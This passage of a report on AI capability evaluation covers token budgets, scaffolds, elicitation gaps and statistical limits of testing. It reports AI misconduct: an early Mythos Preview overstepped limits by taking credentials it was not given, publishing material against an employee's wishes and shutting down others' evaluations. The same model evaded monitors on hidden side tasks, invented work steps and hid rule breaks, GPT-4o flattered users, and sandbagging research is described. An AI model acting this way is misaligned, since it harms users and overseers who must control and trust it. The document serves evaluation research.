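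Testers who try harder can also end up exploiting a flaw in the test. On a second class of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 over 20 attempts, but Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the problems had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. Without that solution, the score was 0.55. They also warned that these tasks were small, self-contained puzzles, very different from the work of an independent security researcher.

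### Larger token budgets

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to pay for very long runs, because most models lost track of their work and stopped making progress. In the hacking tests described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

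In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined whether the same was true in other fields. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also used AISI's earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models, including Mythos Preview.

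On the five main benchmarks, all the models used one simple scaffold and had ten attempts at each task. In five of the attempts, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether the answer was right, or was shown a partial score on the medical benchmark, and the attempt ended once the answer was fully correct. Otherwise, both kinds of attempt ended when the model had submitted 999 answers, run out of tokens, or given equivalent answers three times in a row. Whenever the working text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary of it.

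The researchers then plotted each model's score against the number of tokens used. To decide whether a curve had flattened, they compared the score y at the budget cap with the score at half the cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

This gives the rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they counted any rate below 1 as flat. For example, a model that scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 60.6% at 10 million is still improving by about 2 points per tenfold increase.

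| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Had the curves flattened by the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | Not for any of the six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | For some models |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | For the two oldest models, mostly not for later ones |
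| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | For most models, but only beyond the usual budget |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | For all six, within the usual budget |
| 71 short hacking exercises | – | 50 million | – | Not for any of the ten models |
| The Last Ones, a simulated network attack in 32 steps | – | 100 million | – | For two of the five models |

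The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the cap was only about 1.4 times the top of the usual range. The gain works out to about 9 points per tenfold increase, not far below the figure for FrontierMath. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

HealthBench is the clearest case of a flat curve, but effort still made a difference there. Letting models resubmit raised the share of conversations with a good answer by 14 points, and 90% of that gain came within three submissions. Splitting the tokens among ten separate attempts, rather than using them on one, raised the share from 50% to 78%. These figures count the best answer in each case, which someone has to recognise. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, HealthBench scores fell more than any others, because models often reached a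 good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Feedback had its largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model resubmit its answer added 25 points when it was told whether the answer was right and 9 when it was not. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic mainly where answers can be checked externally, as with code or formal proofs.

Separate attempts helped much less on the mathematics and software benchmarks, where a model needs many steps to make progress. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split across ten attempts. An evaluator who reports only the total number of tokens therefore leaves out part of the method, which is how those tokens were divided among attempts.

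The study probably understates what the models can do, because it used one general scaffold without tuning it for particular benchmarks. Performance levelled off with that set-up, but might have kept improving with a different one.

### Time horizons and the apparent pace of progress

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. When AISI tracks hacking ability by task length, it often uses an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working hours, at which a model succeeds four times out of five. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the current frontier's horizon at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

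This is apparently because longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's hacking tasks and a set of software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed grew roughly as the time a person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long would then need about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones where newer models have an advantage. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

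McFadyen and colleagues reached a compatible result by examining individual tasks. Newer models improved mainly because they could solve more tasks, and more consistently, while their token savings were less regular. An evaluator who reuses last year's budget to keep results comparable may therefore miss much of this year's improvement.

AISI has tested the link between human time and tokens only in hacking and software, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The 14-hour figure is a statistical estimate for well-defined exercises, so it does not mean a model can replace a security specialist for 14 hours of ordinary work.

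### A controlled comparison of scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) held the tasks fixed and varied the scaffold. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts per question. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second has a planner that divides up the task, an actor that carries out the parts and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before using any tools.

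The largest difference was 28 points, on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This comparison leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault involving Anthropic's web tool. When Starace counted those attempts as wrong answers, the difference shrank to 14 points. The fault could have been more common on questions that depended heavily on the web, in which case leaving the attempts out would make the more elaborate scaffolds look better than they were. ReAct also had a different web browser and no text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools. Opus did about equally well with the other two scaffolds, which shared a set of tools.

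Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the gap did not shrink with capability. GPT-5.5's score on the harder questions varied by only 6 points.

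No scaffold was best for every model. A scaffold that had the model write a plan first gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest score on the harder questions, 86%, at the lowest cost per correct answer. The same scaffold reduced Haiku's score on the easier questions to 23%. Testers who compare models using a single scaffold may therefore unintentionally favour one company's models.

### What published papers leave out

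Readers could allow for these effects if researchers described their settings, but most do not. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They could obtain the full text of 4,766 and used a language model to extract the details from those.

Only 18% of the full-text papers gave the date of the tests. Of those that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, 21% disclosed whether it was on, and of those that tested models that can use tools, 6% reported whether the model had any. About 1% disclosed every setting that applied. Yet just over half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested.

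The models were also often out of date. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's index of general capability. This gap is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap has been growing by about 4 points a year. Its size is less certain than its direction, because Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume that most tests took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points.

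Several modest shortfalls can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each preserved 90% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, only 39% would remain. They did not repeat any of the published experiments, so they cannot tell how many of the failures would become successes with a current model and better tools. But a doctor who reads that "AI" failed at a diagnosis usually cannot tell how hard the researchers tried to make it succeed.

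### Planting a known ability

A comparison of two scaffolds shows which one draws out more, but not how much both of them miss. To measure that, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by locking an ability behind a password:

1. They collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a much weaker one.
2. They fine-tuned a model to give weak answers to ordinary prompts, and strong answers when the prompt contained the password.
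3. They measured its performance with the password, which showed what it could really do.
4. They tried to recover that performance without the password.

Suppose a locked model solves 10% of problems normally and 60% with the password. If fine-tuning without the password raises its score to 50%, the testers have recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, and they know an elicitation gap of 10 points remains.

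In the experiments, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

Examples from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model outperformed the weaker model but stayed below its own known level, however many examples it saw. When testers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability if the model's starting attempts were good enough. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples. This is a serious limitation because testers are least likely to expect those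 abilities.

A password lock might also be easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more adversarial test. One team trained a set of models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed what they could do by underperforming on certain tests. A second team had to identify which ones. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden performance. Fine-tuning on one correct answer from the relevant test restored it fully in every sandbagging model, but fine-tuning on other tests did not.

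The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a sudden rise in score did not show that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that all their sandbagging models in the main game came from one base model. They also think a model that underperforms for reasons of its own could be harder to unlock than one with a password.

More recent work therefore tries to plant abilities that are harder to recover. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that success against an easily unlocked model is weak evidence of how well a method works. They trained a model to report simple security flaws in code but withhold those that a weaker supervising model would probably miss. Before this training, the model found about 71% of the harder flaws in the test set, compared with 8% for the supervisor.

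The researchers then trained the model to resist several elicitation methods, including repeated questioning and fine-tuning. They checked its written reasoning to confirm that it still recognised the flaws, because the training might have destroyed this ability instead of hiding it. The model resisted prompting well but only partly resisted further training. Finke and colleagues do not claim that it would withstand stronger methods.

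Researchers have also begun to test new methods on more than one kind of locked model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, a 2026 paper, uses both an ordinary password-locked model and one whose internal activity also changes when the password is absent. The researchers write the first words of the model's answer, which recovers part of the ability, and use that partial recovery to guide their search. They do not use the password for this, to keep the test fair.

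### When can testers stop?

Testers cannot use planted abilities to measure how large the gap is in a new model, so they need another way to decide when to stop. That decision depends partly on what they want to know. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a model's average performance, which takes a large sample to estimate, from the upper limit of what it can achieve. Testers may learn more about the upper limit from a few difficult tasks in which they can examine each failure and remove avoidable obstacles.

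One option is to continue testing until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way, by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. The independent evaluator METR used a related check in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compared commercial coding scaffolds with METR's own. METR plotted scores by tokens used and looked for a sudden rise just before the limit, which could mean that the model had rushed to submit answers as its budget ran out.

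A curve can flatten below what a model can achieve with better tools. Glazunov and Brand expected scores from repeating Meta's original prompt to level off at around 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo reached 1.00 with better tools. Testers also need to check the level at which a curve flattens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, but Sonnet had made little progress and Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps.

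Testers can match their effort to the people who might misuse the model. A fraudster may have a cheap subscription and little technical skill, while a government can pay for specialists and large amounts of computing. If outsiders can obtain the weights, testers should also include fine-tuning. Even runs with a high token limit can be affordable. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluators pay more because they have to repeat many tasks. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

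Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that 100 attempts produce 2 successes when each attempt costs $2, 25 when each costs $10, and 30 when each costs $50. The cost per success is then $100, $40 and about $167, so the middle budget is the most economical. That budget suits a criminal who wants to make money from many targets. But a government that needs to break into one particular network might pay for the largest budget, so stopping tests at the most economical one is not safe for every threat. As prices fall, more people will also be able to afford attempts that are expensive today.

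The remaining option is a fixed protocol. In 2025, AISI introduced a checklist for its teams, with steps to set a baseline, run a pilot, keep test material out of the examples used for tuning, repair gross failures and try prompting techniques that might help. Teams report both successful and unsuccessful methods. The protocol makes results easier to compare and prevents testers from giving up after one poor prompt, but it cannot guarantee that the checklist includes the technique that works on a new model.

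For tracking progress, McFadyen and colleagues recommend giving every model the same protocol over the same wide range of token budgets. This seems better than a single fixed limit because it keeps the comparison fair and still shows what newer models can do with more tokens. For a decision about release, testers should at least match the likely attacker's resources, and go further if performance is still rising at that level. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is working on ways to forecast large-budget results from smaller runs.

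## What is discovered only after a model is in use?

A larger token budget helps testers only on the tasks they have thought to run. Once a model is in use, people give it other tasks, connect it to other tools and keep it running for longer. Some of them find capabilities that the tests missed, and these discoveries also help show how incomplete the tests were.

Tests miss things for four main reasons. Sometimes nobody looked, or testers looked with too little effort. In other cases, the tool or problem that reveals an ability did not exist yet, or the behaviour appears only in long or varied use. Several of the cases below have more than one cause, so the table lists the main one:

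| Discovery | Model came into use | People found it | Main reason tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 does much better at arithmetic when it writes out its steps | June 2020 | 2022 | Too little effort |
| Mythos Preview can find mathematical flaws in cryptography | February 2026, inside Anthropic | By June 2026 | Too little effort |
| OpenAI's o3 can locate many photographs | 16 April 2025 | Within days | Nobody looked, though a new tool also helped |
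| An update made GPT-4o flatter its users | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | Nobody looked |
| Mythos Preview gets around restrictions to finish a task | February 2026, inside Anthropic | The following weeks | Long and varied use |

### Better prompts and longer searches

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) showed that giving GPT-3 a few worked examples, with the reasoning written out, could greatly improve its arithmetic. On a set of school mathematics problems, the score of one GPT-3 model rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, 2022) then showed that the examples were unnecessary. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the score on an easier set of problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

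Both teams got these results with a version that OpenAI had trained further since 2020, so the original model might have gained less. But the method needed no new software or training, and anyone with access to the model could have typed that sentence.

The attack on HAWK took far more effort. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and published research. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then made it work. The researcher in charge was not a specialist in this kind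 of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For a small version of the scheme, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Anthropic's system card from April had reported tests on hacking puzzles and attacks on software, but no search for new attacks on a cipher or signature scheme. Even if testers had included such a search, an ordinary budget might have been too small. $100,000 would pay for about 10,000 runs of AISI's hacking tests, at the reported average of about $10 per run.

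A second result shows more directly how a weak attempt can mislead testers. AES is a very widely used cipher, and Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve on known attacks against a weakened form of it that cryptographers study. In its first runs, the model concluded that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then wrote that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model rewrote its scaffold to search for new ideas, and after a few more reminders it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure. The success was also hard to score, because two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

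### A factoring record

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. Cryptographers measure progress in factoring with a published list of such products. Gudipati (2026) records in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, an entry in a database of primes, that Eric Lu factored the 260-digit number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, breaking a record from February 2020. RSA-260 is 862 bits long, and Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that an RSA key of that length is about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key.

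It is unclear whether AI contributed. Scientific American reported that Lu had seemingly not used AI, but noted conflicting reports from Devin, an AI system that the company Cognition is developing.

An ability can depend on tools that do not exist yet. Suppose an AI agent broke such a record by adapting existing factoring software to run on a large set of processors. Anyone could easily check the answer by multiplying the two primes and comparing the product with the original number. But earlier testers would not have had the adapted software, because it would not have existed until the agent wrote it. They could have measured how well a model moves programs onto new hardware, a familiar coding skill. They would still have had to guess that this skill, applied to one particular program, could break a record that had lasted six years.

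### Finding where a photograph was taken

OpenAI (2025) published a system card with o3 on 16 April. The card reports no test of whether o3 could work out where a photograph was taken. The closest tests it reports are about identifying people in photographs and making unsupported guesses about them, such as their jobs. OpenAI may have tested photo location without publishing the results.

Within days, users were sharing examples. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* tried eight pictures and counted five correct answers, apparently including one that named the right city but a garden a mile away. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* used one Google Street View picture and unpublished personal photographs, all flipped horizontally and stripped of hidden location data. From a picture of rocks and an invented flag, o3 correctly guessed a location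 near the village of Gorak Shep in Nepal. Its guess for the Street View picture, a featureless plain, was about 110 miles off, but it guessed that a house in Michigan was in Minnesota. The test used a very long prompt by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said it markedly improved o3's guesses.

Other users got less impressive results. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* describes one reader's trial with ten photographs, in which o3 identified the exact resort in one but mistook central Illinois for Japan in another, an error of 10,500 kilometres. The reader concluded that o3 did best with tourist destinations. An evaluator who tested its ability to locate photographs only on ordinary streets could therefore have underestimated that ability.

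o3's new ability to crop and enlarge images probably helped as well. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), o3 and the smaller o4-mini were the company's first models to work with images during their reasoning. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, describes o3 cropping and enlarging parts of a picture for more than six minutes. Its first guess was about 200 miles off, and its second was right. But Willison had also been impressed by earlier Claude models that could not zoom, so testers already had reason to test for this capability without the new tool.

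### A written rule without a test

The GPT-4o case is more awkward for OpenAI because the behaviour broke a rule the company had already written down. Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. After the update of 24 April 2025, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

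OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the tests used to approve an update tracked sycophancy. In a traceability record like the one in the torque example, sycophancy would appear as a requirement with no test beside it. An engineer checking that each requirement had a test would have noticed the gap without knowing anything about how the model worked.

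The tests OpenAI did run looked good. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, using measures such as thumbs-up ratings. The update had also used these ratings as a training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval could do well in both training and testing. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

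Testing the update on more people in the same way would not have helped much, because OpenAI lacked a measure that would count flattery as a fault. The flattery was common enough to notice within a weekend, so the users in the A/B test had probably already encountered it.

### What 24 hours of testing found in Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to find problems in Mythos Preview before its staff began using it widely. For 24 hours, the company kept an early version out of its internal coding tools and let only a small group test it. The group ran about a dozen short assessments in parallel, including automated audits, attempts to make the model steal its own weights, and a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff.

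Anthropic reports that the group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to help steal weights, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor detecting them, and it sometimes invented steps in its work or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The group recommended going ahead with internal use, which began on 24 February 2026.

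The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials, and several times obtained ones that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. One version published technical material online against the wishes of the employee it was working for. Another, asked to stop one evaluation, shut down similar evaluations that other people were running, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

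Anthropic gives several reasons why the 24-hour test missed this. Its auditor model struggled to imitate very long sessions on computers connected to a network. The worst actions were rare, so finding them would have taken many more transcripts. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work the rest of the staff would bring, and the short deadline encouraged them to look for obvious failures.

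Mythos Preview's greater ability also made its mistakes more serious. In tests that isolated its decisions, every version looked less risky than Opus 4.6. Staff then trusted it with more access and supervised it less, so its rare bad decisions had larger consequences. Testers who measure only how often a model chooses badly would miss this change in how people use it.

### How many trials do testers and users make?

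The formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance of seeing a rare behaviour at least once in a given number of conversations, and it shows why such behaviour often appears only after release. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts. On the user side, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each of them had just one conversation a week, the comparison would look like this:

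| How often the behaviour occurs | 1,000 test conversations | 100,000 test conversations | One week of 500 million user conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% chance of at least one case | Almost certain | About 500,000 cases |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% chance | 63% chance | About 5,000 cases |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% chance | 10% chance | About 500 cases |

The last row is realistic for some behaviour. Anthropic monitored transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool, and found that fewer than one in a million contained a clear case of an early Mythos Preview version hiding that it had broken a rule.

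Testers can narrow the gap by choosing scenarios that provoke the behaviour. If a scenario makes a one-in-a-million action 100 times as likely, 100,000 tests should produce about ten cases. But this only works when testers already suspect what might go wrong. They also tend to repeat a limited set of scenarios, whereas users bring their own photographs, programs and personal problems.

However, people do not find every case that occurs. Testers score or read their transcripts, but many users will not recognise a problem or report it. If users reported one case in a hundred, the 500 cases in the last row would produce five reports, scattered among a week's other complaints. Anthropic found the incidents among far fewer users than ChatGPT has, partly because software was checking what the model did in its employees' sessions.

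### Are these really new abilities?

A sceptic could say that many of these discoveries only refine abilities that someone had already measured. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) includes tests of how an earlier model that could interpret images did at working out where photos were taken. In a public benchmark that Astral Codex Ten cites, the older model o1 scored slightly higher than o3, and GPT-4o was not far behind. The other cases have similar precedents. A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack extends well-known tools rather than inventing fundamentally new mathematics. GPT-3's testers measured its arithmetic from the start.

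Use can also make an ability look newer or larger than it is. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.

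The reply is largely right about the names of the abilities, but safety decisions usually depend on how strong those abilities are. In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4V generally could not locate a photograph more precisely than the city, and gave this as a reason the model was less likely to reveal someone's exact whereabouts. That reasoning no longer holds for a model that can sometimes identify the particular beach or resort. OpenAI cautioned in the o3 card that its results were lower bounds, which better prompts, longer runs or different scaffolds might exceed, but it reported no result for photo location to which that caution could apply.

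Another reply is that a developer can first release a model to a limited group of users, which is itself a form of testing. OpenAI gave GPT-4V to more than 1,000 early testers over three months. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people, began a separate pilot with nearly 200 users in March 2023 and had 16,000 by September. These users requested about 25,000 image descriptions a day. At that rate, an error that occurs once in 100,000 descriptions would appear roughly every four days. One user reported that the model had confidently described a menu item that wasn't there. OpenAI also studied a sample of the early testers' requests and used what it learned to improve its evaluations.

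This resembles the track trial with ordinary drivers in the torque example, and can reveal needs and failures that nobody had written down. Its value depends on who takes part and what they do. Blind users who want help with menus are unlikely to try to trace a stranger from a holiday photograph. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to a small number of outside partners in a pilot. None reported a serious incident of the kind that Anthropic's own staff had encountered dozens of times.

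## Can testing show that a model lacks an ability?

The outside partners' uneventful pilot of Mythos Preview did not prove the model unable to do what Anthropic's staff had seen it do. Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and the same is true of abilities. One genuine success proves that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one would require every combination of prompt, tools and budget to fail, and testers can never try them all.

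Failures are still evidence, and in some cases testers can calculate how much they are worth.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task. If its true chance of success is p, a run of failures this long has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any p that would make the run less than 5% likely. The upper bound is therefore the p for which:

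(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the resulting bound, three divided by the number of trials, the rule of three. In the imagined check on whether Claude denies being an AI, 3,000 conversations without a denial gave a bound of 0.1%. A model that succeeded at something dangerous in 0.1% of uses would succeed a million times in a billion uses.

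A low success rate also gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. Those attempts would cost about $10,000 at AISI's average of about $10 a run.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repetition on refusals. They gave five small, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They took each model's single most likely answer, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers to every request:

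| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and over so many samples its mistakes add up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would put 63% of requests in the last column. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs much less often, unless its error rate varies between models.

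Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is one two-thousandth as likely to give each of them. The estimate is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers. On their benchmarks, this method matched brute-force estimates with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples. But harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is not a reliable guide to another.

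The rule of three has a similar weakness, because it treats the attempts as random draws from the conditions of real use. If testers try 3,000 times with a poor prompt, the bound applies only to that prompt.

### What critical software needs

Engineers of safety-critical software did this arithmetic decades ago. Aviation authorities commonly expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support that figure. That would take about 342,000 years on one machine, or 342 years on a thousand machines.

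Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method then available avoided the problem. They argued that experiments cannot establish that two versions of a program, written by separate teams, fail independently at very low rates. Independence matters because two versions that each fail on one input in 10,000 will both fail on only one in 100 million if their failures are independent. The same objection applies to an AI developer who multiplies the failure rate of a model's refusals by that of a filter, because a request that gets past one may well get past the other.

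In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini give a rule of thumb for this limit. If a system has run for some time without failing, and testers had no strong opinion about it beforehand, they should give it roughly even odds of running that long again without failing. Likewise, if testers consider every success rate equally plausible at the start and then see a model fail 100,000 attempts, they should give even odds that it will fail all of the next 100,000. The chance that it will fail all of the next 10 million is about 1%. Littlewood and Strigini thought other evidence, such as a good development process and experience with earlier products, could add only modestly to what testing shows.

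### Estimating what testers have not seen

The rule of three works for an ability that someone has named. To deal with abilities nobody has listed, testers need to estimate how much unfamiliar behaviour remains. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method for this from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest and keeps catching species for the first time can infer that many others are still undiscovered. Böhme treats each test input as a captured insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new species is:

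U ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of tests.

Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that generates random test inputs, on a widely used image library. Each combination of a path through the code and whether the program crashed counted as a species. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new path was about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

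The program never crashed during testing. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the Good–Turing estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. The rule of three, applied to crashes alone, gives a much lower limit of about 0.02 in a million. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for discovery because it covers every kind of behaviour the tester can tell apart, including kinds nobody thought to look for.

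A red team could use the same formula. If it runs 2,000 sessions and sees 12 kinds of problem exactly once, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 0.6%. That figure is very uncertain, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the estimate is within this distance of the truth after N samples:

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 2,000 sessions and 95% confidence, the error bound is about 11 percentage points. The bound holds for any distribution of problems, so the actual error is usually smaller. Lowering the bound to one point would take about 257,000 sessions. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how much a language model knows beyond what its answers reveal, uses a smoothed version of the estimate because the plain one varies so much from sample to sample.

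Testers can also mislead themselves by checking the estimate after every session and stopping when it looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid whenever testers decide to stop. It rests on an imaginary bet against the claim that at least 1% of sessions would still reveal a new kind of failure. In the simplest version, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.01 after each session without a new kind of failure and by 0.01 after each session with one. If the claim is true, the bet is at best fair, and the gambler has no more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. If the gambler does reach that amount, testers can reject the claim with 95% confidence.

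That takes 302 sessions if no new failure appears, almost exactly the number the rule of three requires. Early sessions usually reveal several new failures, which would ruin a single gambler, so the full algorithm spreads the money over many bets with different sizes and starting times. Li and colleagues obtained tighter bounds with it on records of real coding agents at work than with a simple corrected Good–Turing estimate.

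### Why a new elicitation method voids the estimate

All these estimates depend on who or what does the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that a fuzzer's estimate reflects the machine's random choices, whereas a release decision concerns users. They apply the same formula to reports from beta testers, treating each report as a random draw from the user population. The resulting estimate is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it reached or exceeded the true value in 53% of samples.

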